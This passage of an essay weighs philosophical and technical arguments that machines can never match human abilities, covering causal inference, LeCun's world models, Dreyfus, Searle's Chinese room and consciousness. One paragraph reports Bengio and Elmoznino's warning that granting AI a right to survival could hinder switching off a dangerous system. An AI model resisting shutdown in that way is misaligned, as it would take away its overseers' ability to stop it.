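Limits on causal knowledge look more serious because they don't depend on how the machine works. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes questions about what one would see, what would happen if one acted, and what would have happened if one had acted differently. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the gap between seeing and acting with two variables, whether a patient takes a drug and whether the patient recovers.

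Suppose the records cover 400 patients. Of the 200 who took the drug, 100 recovered, as did 100 of the 200 who didn't. The drug may do nothing, in which case 200 would still recover if everyone took it. Or it may be that the drug would have cured the 100 patients who stayed ill without it, and makes no difference to the other 300. Then 300 would recover if everyone took it. The records are the same in both cases, so we couldn't tell which is true even with a million more records of the same kind.

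Researchers can easily tell the two cases apart with an experiment. If they toss a coin to decide who gets the drug, about half of the treated patients will recover in the first case and about three quarters in the second.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such ambiguity is normal. For almost any system of causes, in a precise mathematical sense of "almost any", observations alone can't answer every question about the effects of actions, no matter how much data or computing power is available. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proved that this also holds for neural networks, even ones expressive enough to represent the true causes perfectly. Bengio co-authored that paper four years before the London panel.

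Background knowledge can also remove the limit. If researchers know that nothing influences both who takes the drug and who recovers, the 400 records are enough to show that the drug has no effect on the recovery rate. Pearl, whom Xia and colleagues quote, said that deep-learning systems would never answer questions about interventions, but he limited this claim to systems that learn purely from observations and have no causal model.

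People are subject to the same theorem. Doctors who had only those 400 records couldn't tell whether to prescribe the drug, which is why medicine relies on randomised trials. Even trials can't answer every question. If half of all patients would recover only with the drug and the other half only without it, a trial would find 50 percent recovering in both groups, just as it would if the drug did nothing. No person or machine could tell from this result whether a patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it.

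A language model's training text includes descriptions of experiments and their results as well as passive records. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a system could learn to experiment just by studying others. They trained it to imitate an expert who changed each of five variables to see what happened, then used the findings to make one variable as large as possible. Variable D never affected variable E in the training examples, but it did in the test. The system discovered this by experimenting and scored close to the maximum. To do so, it had to be able to act during the test, not just watch.

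*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that a system must have learned an approximate model of what causes what if it copes well with a large enough set of *distribution shifts*, which are differences between the situations it was trained on and those it meets in use. Machines that adapt as widely as people do will therefore need causal knowledge, but these theorems do not rule out a machine that can act acquiring it.

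### LeCun's case for another route

Yann LeCun's doubts about language models are partly about causal knowledge. He set them out in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google. LeCun thinks an intelligent system needs a *world model*, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and a possible action. Such a system can plan by searching for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal state. He points out that babies of about eight months experiment with gravity by systematically throwing toys from their high chairs and watching them fall.

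LeCun doubts that predicting every detail is a good way to learn such a model. Predicting text works because a model can assign a probability to each of a limited number of words. Nobody knows how to do this for all the possible next frames of a video. Physicists avoid a similar problem by ignoring where each molecule is when they predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume. His alternative, the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* or JEPA, also tries to ignore unpredictable details. One network learns to summarize the input without them, and another learns to predict the next summary. The main difficulty is to stop the first network from producing the same summary for every input, which would make prediction easy but useless.

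LeCun also objects that developers improve language models by training them on experts' answers, which can never cover every question. When asked a question they don't cover, a model that seemed very clever suddenly gives a nonsensical reply. This objection is now somewhat weaker in mathematics, where models have since proved results that no expert could have supplied. LeCun himself notes that computers can check programs and proofs, so developers don't need people to rate every answer. The objection remains stronger for questions whose answers can't be checked automatically.

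LeCun's claim that language models don't search is also about "pure" ones. He accepts that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, but he calls this a very primitive form of search and says these systems are no longer pure language models. If so, his objection may not apply to the leading systems. LeCun now runs a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, that works on his alternative, so he has a stake in the question as well as expertise.

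Many researchers shared his doubts about scaling, at least until recently. In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, most respondents doubted that scaling would be enough to reach AGI. The survey came well before AI's mathematical results of 2026, and some respondents might answer differently now. Someone who expected a new method to reach AGI within five years could also have given the same answer as someone who thought AGI impossible.

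LeCun belongs to the first group. He thinks a few conceptual breakthroughs are missing, but says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. The systems he wants to build instead of language models are also neural networks running on digital computers. He and Bengio may disagree about how much language models can contribute, but LeCun is, if anything, more confident that research will produce machines with human-level intelligence.

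## Are living minds too open-ended to be modelled?

LeCun expects a new kind of neural network to learn how the world works by predicting it. Some philosophers and biologists think the everyday world is too open-ended for any program to do this. They argue that living things deal with new situations in a way that nobody could write down, list or model. Most of them accept that minds are physical, and they don't rely on Gödel or complexity theory. People also face this open-ended world after learning from a limited past, so such an argument has to explain what lets people cope and why no machine could have it.

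### The frame problem

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI in the 1960s, when researchers were trying to build intelligence out of written facts and rules. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalls that Marvin Minsky, the head of MIT's AI laboratory, thought a few million facts would give a machine common sense. Dreyfus thought it would be much harder for the machine to know which facts mattered at a given moment than to store them.

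One version of this difficulty is the *frame problem*. When something changes, a program that stores a description of the world has to work out which of its facts still hold. Suppose a robot opens a classroom window. The room will get cooler and noisier, and loose papers may blow away, but the writing on the blackboard, the number of desks and the capital of France will stay the same. A person never considers most of these facts. A program that checks every fact after every action will soon fall behind, and one that checks only the relevant facts needs a way to identify them first. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the problem more broadly, as explaining how anything that isn't magic can be sensitive to what is relevant in its context.

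Minsky suggested giving programs frames, which are descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, that list the facts that normally matter there. Dreyfus objected that the program would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party. He argued that it would need a second frame to do this, a third to choose the second, and so on without end.

Exceptions are also hard to model. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its past results and its jockey. But an experienced gambler who hears that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner, can see that this might decide the race. Nobody could list all such facts beforehand, because almost anything can matter.

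Dreyfus thought people avoid the problem because they don't normally act on stored descriptions. Drawing on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he argued that skilled action is a direct, bodily response to a situation. When the classroom gets too warm, a teacher feels drawn to open a window without inferring this from a set of facts. With experience, the things that matter stand out more and the rest fades into the background.

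He found a possible explanation of how brains do this in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on rabbits. When a rabbit learns that a new smell matters, its brain's patterns of activity for all the other smells shift as well, whereas adding an item to a computer file leaves the existing items unchanged.

Freeman had programmed this model on a computer, and Dreyfus thought it might be on the right track, so he was not claiming that computers can never respond to what matters. He still worried that a machine would find the same things significant as people do only if its program included a detailed model of a human body, with human needs, pleasures and pains, and a cultural background. He thought nobody would ever manage this, but he gave no proof. His argument is strongest against programs made of written rules, and the later history of AI largely supports him there.

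### Does the argument reach systems that learn?

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart took up this question in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* in 1988, when neural networks were becoming popular again. They thought networks avoided the main mistake of rule-based AI, which was to assume that there must be a theory of every part of life. But they suspected the problem of common sense would return in another form.

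A network has to treat new cases like similar old ones, but it isn't obvious which cases are similar. A network that is given the numbers 2, 4 and 8 and has to continue the series could answer 16, by doubling, or 14, by adding 2, then 4, then 6. If it answers 14, it has generalised, but not in the way most people would. Designers can give the network an inductive bias towards answers that people find reasonable. Dreyfus and Dreyfus objected that it would then have only the common sense its designers had built in for that one context. They suggested that a network might need a humanlike body, with human needs and emotions, to share people's sense of what is reasonable.

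Language models are evidence against this suggestion. They learn what people find reasonable from text, without a human body, and in far more contexts than any designer could plan for. A chatbot asked how to cool a stuffy classroom will suggest opening a window, not writing "open windows" on the blackboard. A transformer's attention step also avoids Dreyfus's regress of frames. It compares all the positions in the text at once, using learned weights, so the network doesn't first need a rule for choosing the right rule. Like people, it can still fix on an irrelevant detail or miss a decisive one.

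The argument is stronger for physical skills, because people can't put most of this know-how into words. In 2025, Landgrebe and Smith added material on practical intelligence to the second edition of their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They say this kind of intelligence works unconsciously, and that nobody could ever supply the data to train a machine in it.

However, engineers already collect data of this kind by guiding robots through tasks and recording the movements. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that a robot it had trained partly on such recordings could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never entered. After training in about a hundred places, its model did nearly as well in a new one as a version that had been trained there. The robot still made many mistakes, and putting away dishes is much simpler than nursing, but it had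 learned some practical skill from data and could use it in unfamiliar rooms.

### New uses for an engine block

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, base their argument on *affordances*, the opportunities and obstacles that a situation offers to a being with goals. Their main example is an engine block. Its purpose is to drive a car, but it can also be the chassis of a tractor or a very heavy paperweight. Its cylinders can hold bottles of wine, and its corners can crack coconuts. They argue as follows:

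1. General intelligence includes finding new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of a thing in advance, or deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm can only deduce what follows from the categories and rules it starts with.
4. So no algorithm can find a truly new use, and no digital computer can have general intelligence.

They think that giving the computer a body would not help. A robot trying to open a coconut might bump into the engine block and find that it has a hard, sharp corner. But the robot would have no way of knowing that the sharpness matters, or that pushing the block to the left is useless. If the solution took several steps and the early ones brought no visible progress, the robot could complete it only by luck.

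The conclusion doesn't follow from the second premise, because a program can find a use without having a list of uses. A short program could print every possible string of up to 500 letters and spaces. The output would include a description of every use of an engine block that anyone will ever state that briefly in English. Nearly all of the output would be gibberish, so the hard part is recognising the good ideas. That is the problem of relevance again, and learning systems have made a lot of progress on it.

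The third premise may be true, but only in a sense that also applies to people. Everything a person sees reaches the brain through about a million nerve fibres from each eye, and learning adds no new ones. People form new categories, such as "good for cracking coconuts", out of these signals, and a neural network can likewise form new categories out of pixels. Roli and colleagues reply that whatever a network finds was already implicit in its data and in the goal its designers chose, but by the same standard, what people find is implicit in their nerve signals.

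A 2002 experiment is a fairly direct counterexample. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had a program try many ways of connecting transistors, searching for a circuit that would produce a regular oscillation. One successful circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from a nearby computer, rather than generating the oscillation itself. Nothing in the program's code represented radio or aerials. The experimenters had chosen the goal, but the program found a use for the circuit board that they had not foreseen.

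Robots can now also draw on what people have written about objects. In 2023 Google DeepMind asked its robot model RT-2 which of several objects would be useful for hammering a nail, and it chose a rock. It had probably learned from web pages that rocks can serve as hammers. Most human improvisation also relies on things people have seen or heard about, and a handyman who uses a rock as a hammer is still being resourceful even if he got the idea from someone else.

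Roli and colleagues admit that observers might be unable to tell true agency from a sophisticated imitation, and that their argument might then have no practical importance. They answer that their account of agency explains more about living things. This may matter to biologists, but Bengio's claim is about what machines can do, so an imitation that always found a way to open the coconut would satisfy it.

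### Must an agent keep itself alive?

Jaeger's later argument is about where goals come from. A living cell takes in nutrients and uses them to make its own proteins and fats. It also maintains the conditions those parts need to fold and fit together. Biologists call a system that continually makes itself in this way *autopoietic*. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that this gives every organism, even a bacterium, the goal of staying alive, which nobody assigned to it. Programs get their goals from people. Because Jaeger counts setting one's own goals as part of general intelligence, he concludes that algorithms will never be generally intelligent.

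Jaeger was still defending this kind of view in July 2026. The Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026) covers his paper *The Cyborg Myth*, in which he argues that people could not seamlessly replace themselves with machine parts over time. This contradicts the story about the surgeon who swaps neurons for chips. The episode also presents the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI.

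Jaeger may be right that only living things have goals of their own, in his sense. But that would determine what counts as an agent without limiting what a machine can get done, and he accepts that algorithms may outdo people at specific cognitive tasks. Human workers also spend much of their time on goals that other people set, and they can still do those tasks well, as when a nurse gives the right dose because the hospital requires it.

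A stronger version of his argument would be that a machine with no needs of its own will overlook new problems, or keep pursuing a goal that has stopped making sense. This is a claim about performance, and the fact that a machine's goals come from outside isn't enough to support it. A machine told to keep the patients on a ward safe would have to work out many smaller goals for itself. The human drive to survive also came from outside, since natural selection favoured ancestors who had it.

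Roli and colleagues also say that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so nothing in them comes from the history of the system's own organisation. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* answers that a language model's weights are such a history, because training has shaped them. This seems right, since two models with different training will respond differently to the same question, as two people with different pasts will.

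There may also be no sharp line between living and non-living organisation. The philosopher Matt Segall (2024), contrasting his view with Jaeger's in *Evolution as Cosmic Cognition*, holds that biological organisation is a matter of degree. If so, artefacts might acquire more and more of it. Even Jaeger predicts that if anyone ever creates AGI, it will come out of a biological laboratory, and Roli and colleagues mention robots made of living cells. Their arguments therefore don't rule out Bengio's claim if "machine" includes anything that people make.

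### Averages that mislead

Without claiming that life has a special kind of purpose, Landgrebe and Smith argue that the human mind is a *complex system*, meaning roughly one whose parts and surroundings keep changing and which never settles into a regular pattern. They think mathematics cannot adequately model such a system. Because computers can only run mathematical models, Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no program could reproduce what a mind does. In a review of their book, also titled *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Saba (2022) called this "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI".

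The formal part of the argument depends on the idea of ergodicity. A process is *ergodic*, with respect to some quantity X, if the average of X over one very long run equals its average over all possible runs:

lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the average over a single run as the time T grows. The right side, E[X], is the expected value across all runs. Rolling a die is ergodic because one person who rolls it ten thousand times will average about 3.5, and so will ten thousand people who each roll it once. A process is non-ergodic if the two averages differ, or if the average over a single run never settles on a value.

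Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. A player starts with £100 and tosses a coin repeatedly. Heads multiplies the money by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the expected amount of money grows by 5 percent a round. But a player who gets one head and one tail ends up with £100 × 1.5 × 0.6 = £90. The typical factor per round is therefore the square root of 0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5 percent.

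The gap grows quickly. After a hundred rounds, the average over all possible players is about £13,150, but a player with fifty heads and fifty tails has 52 pence. About 86 percent of players have lost money, and a few players' enormous winnings keep the average up. A prediction of one player's result based on this average would usually be badly wrong.

### From non-ergodicity to distribution shift

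A learning system faces a related risk. Training adjusts a program f to reduce its average error on n examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how far the output f(xᵢ) is from the right answer yᵢ. Developers use this kind of average, preferably on examples held back from training, to estimate how well the program will do in future. The estimate is reliable only if future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. If the distribution changes, which is called a distribution shift, a low error on the examples doesn't guarantee a low error on new cases.

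Landgrebe and Smith claim that this shift is always present because people and their surroundings are non-ergodic. On their view, nobody could ever collect an adequate sample of human behaviour, since new behaviour will keep falling outside it. Their 2026 paper asserts that non-ergodicity leads to this shift but doesn't derive it, and their own example shows why a derivation is needed. The player's wealth is non-ergodic, but the same coin determines the factor in every round. A program that watched a few hundred rounds could learn how the gamble works and correctly warn players that they will probably lose.

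Distribution shift can also occur in an ergodic process. If a town's temperature repeats exactly the same cycle every year, the average over one long run equals the average over runs that start on different days of the year, so the process is ergodic. But a program trained only on July would fail in January. Landgrebe and Smith rightly say that the gamble is much simpler than a real complex system, but this doesn't prove the connection between non-ergodicity and distribution shift.

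Distribution shift is a serious problem whatever causes it. A program trained on a supermarket's sales up to 2019 would not have predicted the spring of 2020, when shoppers suddenly bought up all the toilet paper. But a system may cope with a shift even when nothing guarantees that it will. The tidying robot often worked in unfamiliar homes, and in the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the imitation-trained system discovered a causal link that had never appeared in its training examples. How well a system copes depends on what it has learned and what has changed, so the only way to find out is to test it.

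### What lets people cope?

Human beings don't have a guarantee either. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points out that people also act on partial and imperfect models of the world, and asks why a machine couldn't do the same. Landgrebe and Smith answer that intelligence needs no preparation, an idea they take from the philosopher Max Scheler. For him, an animal behaves intelligently when it suddenly does something appropriate, without trial and error, in a situation new to both it and its species. In a reply to their critics, Landgrebe and Smith (2024) give the examples of a foraging parrot, an adult looking after small children in a playground, and a speaker who silences a heckler with a witty answer.

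All of them have had plenty of preparation. The adult was once a child in a playground, and a comedian who is good with hecklers has usually faced many of them. Landgrebe and Smith say that people "have evolved, in brief, to cope". But evolution also adapts creatures to past conditions, and those adaptations can fail when conditions change. Dodos evolved on an island without large predators, so they did not run away when sailors arrived, and they died out within about a century.

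The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), reviewing the book for the journal *Dialectica*, questions whether individuals cope with hurricanes or stock market crashes, which are complex systems by Landgrebe and Smith's definition. The best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes are arguably computer models, which are imperfect. If rough models are good enough for coping, machines can use them too, and if they aren't, people don't cope either.

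In their 2024 reply, Landgrebe and Smith agree that the argument Simon describes is flawed, but they deny having made it. They advise him to stop thinking of the brain as a computer. That advice doesn't explain what people have that machines must lack. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists and don't claim that the brain's dynamics are uncomputable, so they are left arguing that nobody could ever obtain a model good enough to build a machine from.

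### Building without predicting

Simon distinguishes predicting what a particular system will do from simulating how such systems generally behave. Forecasters may never be able to tell weeks ahead exactly where a particular hurricane will strike, but they can simulate storms that form, move and weaken as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, it may be hopeless to predict what your sister will say next Tuesday, but a machine could hold a sensible conversation without doing so. Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand a perfect copy. In their view, nobody can model even a parrot's intelligence at any level of exactness.

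They believe this matters because engineers can build a device to meet given requirements only if a mathematical model predicts how it will behave. But the same 2024 reply contains a counterexample. They write that machines need a testing scheme, but not necessarily a mathematical one, since no mathematical model exists for how friction slows a car or aeroplane tyre. People make tyres anyway and test them. Shepherds bred dogs to herd sheep without a theory of genetics or a model of a dog's brain. Developers of neural networks similarly set up a training process and test the result.

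Landgrebe and Smith also define machines as predictable "logic systems", which would exclude complex ones from the start. Yet they say that a nuclear reactor is a logic system that becomes a complex system when it gets out of control. So engineers can build something that turns into a complex system, even if they don't mean to. Simon argues that neural networks show several features of complex systems during training, and that clusters of living neurons grown in a laboratory certainly show such features. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a program can only produce output that resembles a complex system's to some extent. Bengio's claim requires only that the resemblance be close enough.

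Rapaport mainly objects that Landgrebe and Smith treat the absence of a known method as proof that no method is possible. In the published version of his critique, he compares their reasoning to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. It has been proved that no general method can solve the halting problem, but Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof for complex systems. They cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics, but even great physicists can be wrong about what later mathematicians will discover.

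Smith's own description of the obstacle supports this objection. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022), he says that overcoming it would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, and adds, "We are not holding our breath." Even if he is right that no such revolution is coming, people may not need a mathematical theory of the mind to build a machine that can do what they do, just as they made wine and bread for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was.

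## Do some human activities require understanding, consciousness or being human?

People could build a machine that does their work even if they had no theory of the mind, and then disagree about what they had built. The machine might hold conversations, run a hospital ward and prove theorems, yet understand and feel nothing. Some philosophers think this would make no difference to what it can do. Others think that something such as understanding or feeling is part of what certain activities are, so a machine without it could only imitate them.

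### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that computers understand nothing comes from the philosopher John Searle. He was responding to programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. Suppose that in one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, is served one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Most readers will say he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't include this detail. Schank's programs could give answers of this kind, and some AI researchers said the programs literally understood the stories.

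In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and can tell the symbols apart only by their shapes. He follows rules written in English for matching symbols from one batch with symbols from another and for choosing which ones to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. He eventually gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, which he does understand, and to people outside, both sets of answers are equally good.

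In the room, Searle does everything a computer running the program would do, and he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding, whatever the program is.

Searle's argument grants that the computer behaves perfectly. If someone slips a note under the door asking the way to the station, the reply will give her correct directions. René Descartes made a much stronger claim in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* (2003), he thought a machine could be recognised as one because it could not use language creatively or act appropriately in every kind of situation. If Descartes were right, Bengio would be wrong, but Searle could be right about understanding even if the machine answered every question correctly.

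Alan Turing had already described something similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, by 1948 he had written a chess program for a person to carry out by hand. The person could follow the program and beat an opponent without knowing that the symbols were chess moves, although it is debatable whether they would be playing chess.

### Replies from Berkeley and Yale

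The most common objection is that the man in the room is only part of a larger system, which also includes the rules, the symbols and the scrap paper. According to this *systems reply*, the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some critics say his head would then contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which.

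This answer assumes that if something in his head understood Chinese, he would understand it too. The philosopher David Cole questioned such assumptions with a story in which each of his neurons is conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that these neurons might think only in Chinese, and find it absurd that together they produce someone who understands English. They would be wrong, because a whole can understand something its parts don't. So the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't prove that the room doesn't understand it, though the story doesn't show that the room does.

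The *robot reply* is that the computer needs a connection to the world. If it controlled a robot with a camera, arms and legs, its symbols for hamburgers would be connected to actual hamburgers. Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. He again grants that the robot could walk, hammer nails and eat. He even says that if a robot behaved just like a person, we couldn't resist thinking it had a mind until we learned that it was running a program.

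Searle also points out that a computer simulation of a fire won't burn down the neighbourhood, and asks why a simulation of understanding should understand anything. He may be right about understanding, but the correct answers or well-judged movements that a simulation produces are real answers and movements, just as the result of a simulated calculation is a real result.

Searle says that a machine can obviously think, because "We are precisely such machines," though many people remember his argument as a case against thinking machines in general. He sees no reason in principle why people couldn't build a machine that understands, provided it has the same causal powers as a brain. He denies understanding only to things that would have to get it from a program alone, and he doesn't say there is anything even those couldn't outwardly do.

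### Does behaviour need consciousness?

Searle later restated his conclusion in terms of consciousness. This suggests a more serious objection to Bengio. If some abilities depend on consciousness, and digital computers can't be conscious, then digital computers can't have those abilities.

Some evidence links consciousness to ability in people. Patients with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual part of the brain, say they see nothing in part of their visual field. When asked to guess, many can still point to a light there much more often than chance would predict. But they rarely use this information on their own initiative, so a thirsty patient would be unlikely to reach for a glass of water in the blind area. However, the damage also destroys a lot of ordinary visual processing, so it is hard to tell whether patients are limited by the loss of experience or just by the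 loss of processing.

*Global workspace theory*, which the psychologist Bernard Baars developed in the 1980s, is one account of what consciousness does. Many specialised processes in the brain work at the same time without our being aware of them. Information that wins a competition for attention is broadcast to all of these processes, which makes it conscious. If you smell smoke while reading, for example, the smell becomes available to the processes behind memory, speech and movement, so you can remember the pan on the stove, shout a warning and run. An engineer could build a program with the same kind of broadcast. The program might be conscious if the theory is right, and it would still be able to share information in this useful way even if the theory is wrong about experience.

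*Computational functionalism* is the view that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. On this view, a computer could have even those abilities that depend on consciousness. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) cites a review of scientific theories which concluded that, if the view is true, people could realistically build conscious AI in the near term.

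Other philosophers separate consciousness from behaviour. A philosophical *zombie* is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. An Oxford Philosophical Society handout quotes David Chalmers's description of his own zombie twin, who is awake, reports on his internal states and behaves exactly as Chalmers does. Chalmers thinks such a creature is possible in the broadest sense, but he doesn't think any exist. Someone who agrees can still hold that the actual laws of nature rule zombies out, so that anything with a working human brain is conscious. Zombies also have brains, so they don't show that a computer could behave like a person. But if zombies are possible at all, physical processes are enough to produce human behaviour.

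*Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*, by Flanagan and Polger, defends *conscious inessentialism*, the claim that any intelligent activity people do consciously could in principle be done without consciousness. Todd Moody objected that a planet of zombies, humanlike beings without consciousness, would never invent words like "dream" or "see", since they would have nothing to describe. Flanagan and Polger answer that zombies who kept bumping into trees might shout "Watch out!" and start using "seeing" to mean having one's eyes pointed the right way. They also point out that consciousness did evolve, and that nobody has a good theory of why. It may be essential to human intelligence even if other kinds of intelligence don't need it.

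The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects computational functionalism and thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he says that intelligence is mainly about doing and consciousness mostly about being, and he expects AI to get smarter without becoming conscious. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he allows that consciousness might be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence, but he names no task that an unconscious machine could never do. He also leaves open the possibility that people could make a conscious artefact if it were more like a living thing. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner replies that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems.

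Seth also objects to the story about the surgeon who replaces neurons with chips. Some neurons apparently fire to clear waste products from their own metabolism, so he argues that a perfect silicon replacement would need a silicon metabolism. This is a good objection if the chip has to be like a neuron inside, but if it only has to send the same signals, it could calculate when the neuron would have fired and fire then, even with no waste to clear.

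Some advocates of integrated information theory separate ability from experience even more sharply. They hold that whether a system is conscious depends on its physical causal structure, not on the program it runs. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, notes that if so, human-level AI running on conventional hardware would necessarily be unconscious. This assumes that such AI could exist. Shanahan himself thinks people should wait until they meet human-level AI before deciding whether to call it conscious.

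Today's AI provides some evidence about whether abilities require consciousness. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) reports that scientists broadly agree that current systems are not conscious, but agree much less about why. If they are right, holding a conversation and finding a proof do not require consciousness, although people do both consciously. Otherwise, digital computers can be conscious. Neither possibility supports the objection to Bengio, at least for the abilities machines already have. To defend the objection, someone would have to identify another ability and explain why only a conscious being could have it.

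### Two answers at Harvard

Jackson Kernion, who leads the human feedback program at Anthropic, drew the same distinction between experience and ability at a Harvard panel on 14 September 2026. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic and Microsoft Researchers Weigh Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that he said people and language models differ in experience, not ability, and that the models lack the "continuity of experience" that people bring to every interaction. Part of this gap may be practical, because a system with better memory could remember what a patient said last week, but that would leave open whether the system experiences anything between conversations.

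Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, said he was "p-zero" on artificial general intelligence, meaning he gives it no chance. He compared people who forecast superintelligence to physicists in the 1700s who believed their field was nearly finished. The comparison is a reasonable warning against assuming that little remains to be discovered, but a poor argument for a probability of zero, because those physicists' mistake was to be too sure about what later science would find. Archer also said that models don't do ethical reasoning as people do and that he would never want to call one a friend, but both could be true of a machine that does nearly every human job.

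### Lacking an ability or lacking a status

In friendship and several other activities, it may matter who or what is taking part. The robot at the polling station could mark a ballot but not vote, because it lacked the necessary legal status. Promising, testifying, consenting, taking responsibility and keeping someone company may also require more than skill.

A promise creates an obligation that the other person can hold you to. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling, which was against the airline's rules. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for what it said. The chatbot had no money or legal standing, so someone else had to be responsible. Lawmakers could let machines own money and make binding contracts, as they have done for companies,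 which have no feelings. Some philosophers would add that a sincere promise requires a real intention to keep it. But a machine that reliably kept its promises would have the ability that makes promises useful, whether or not its inner state counted as an intention.

Testifying in court is similar. A speed camera provides evidence but is not a witness, because a witness promises to tell the truth, answers questions about her account and can go to prison for lying. A machine could answer the questions. Giving it a reason to fear prison would be harder, but courts don't always require such guarantees of honesty. In England, for instance, criminal courts hear children under fourteen without an oath. Judges or lawmakers could decide to treat a machine's account as testimony, though they might have good reasons not to.

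Consent depends on who gives it. A surgeon may know exactly what a patient would choose, but she can't consent for him while he is able to decide for himself. Other people can't either, so this limit isn't specific to machines. If he loses the ability to decide, a relative with legal authority could consent for him, and a change in the law could in principle give that authority to a machine.

Taking responsibility involves several things. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong dose, the hospital can pay compensation, find out what went wrong and change its procedures. A machine could investigate and learn from the mistake. But the patient's family may also want someone to be sorry. If the machine feels nothing, it can't be sorry, and giving it new skills or a different legal or social status wouldn't change that.

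Human company is the clearest example of a requirement that a machine can never meet. A widower might enjoy talking to a machine more than to his neighbour, and it might relieve his loneliness better. But if he wants the company of another human being, a machine can't provide it, just as a perfect copy of his late wife's ring wouldn't be the ring she wore. This conceptual barrier is rather trivial, because it follows from the meaning of "human" and doesn't limit what the machine can say, notice or remember.

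These cases do little to weaken Bengio's claim if it is about what machines can bring about. They may still matter a great deal in practice, because people could reserve large areas of work, such as judging criminals or raising children, for other people. People could also grant statuses to machines too readily. Bengio and his student Eric Elmoznino discussed this in *Science* in September 2025. According to Meditations on Digital Minds' *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*, they noted that scientists and philosophers disagree about whether conscious AI is possible, and warned that people who believe in conscious AI may give machines rights. A right to survival would make it harder to switch off a dangerous system. They therefore recommended building AI that seems and functions more like a tool.

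The newsletter supports the recommendation but objects that being certain machines are not conscious would also be risky, since people might then mistreat ones that are. On either view, people decide a machine's status after it has the abilities that raise the question.

### Creativity

On the London panel, Bill Dally said that people should do "what is uniquely human", which he took to be creativity, empathy and understanding how to interact with others. He said it wasn't clear to him that AI would ever do this. He gave no argument in The Singju Post's transcript, but there is a famous one about creativity.

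In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied in 1950 that machines often took him by surprise. He thought that people who find this impossible assume that anyone who knows some facts immediately knows everything that follows from them. He argued that even if the surprise comes from the observer's own creativity, the same could be said when a person surprises us. He also suggested that a machine could learn, and that its teacher might then have little idea what was going on inside it.

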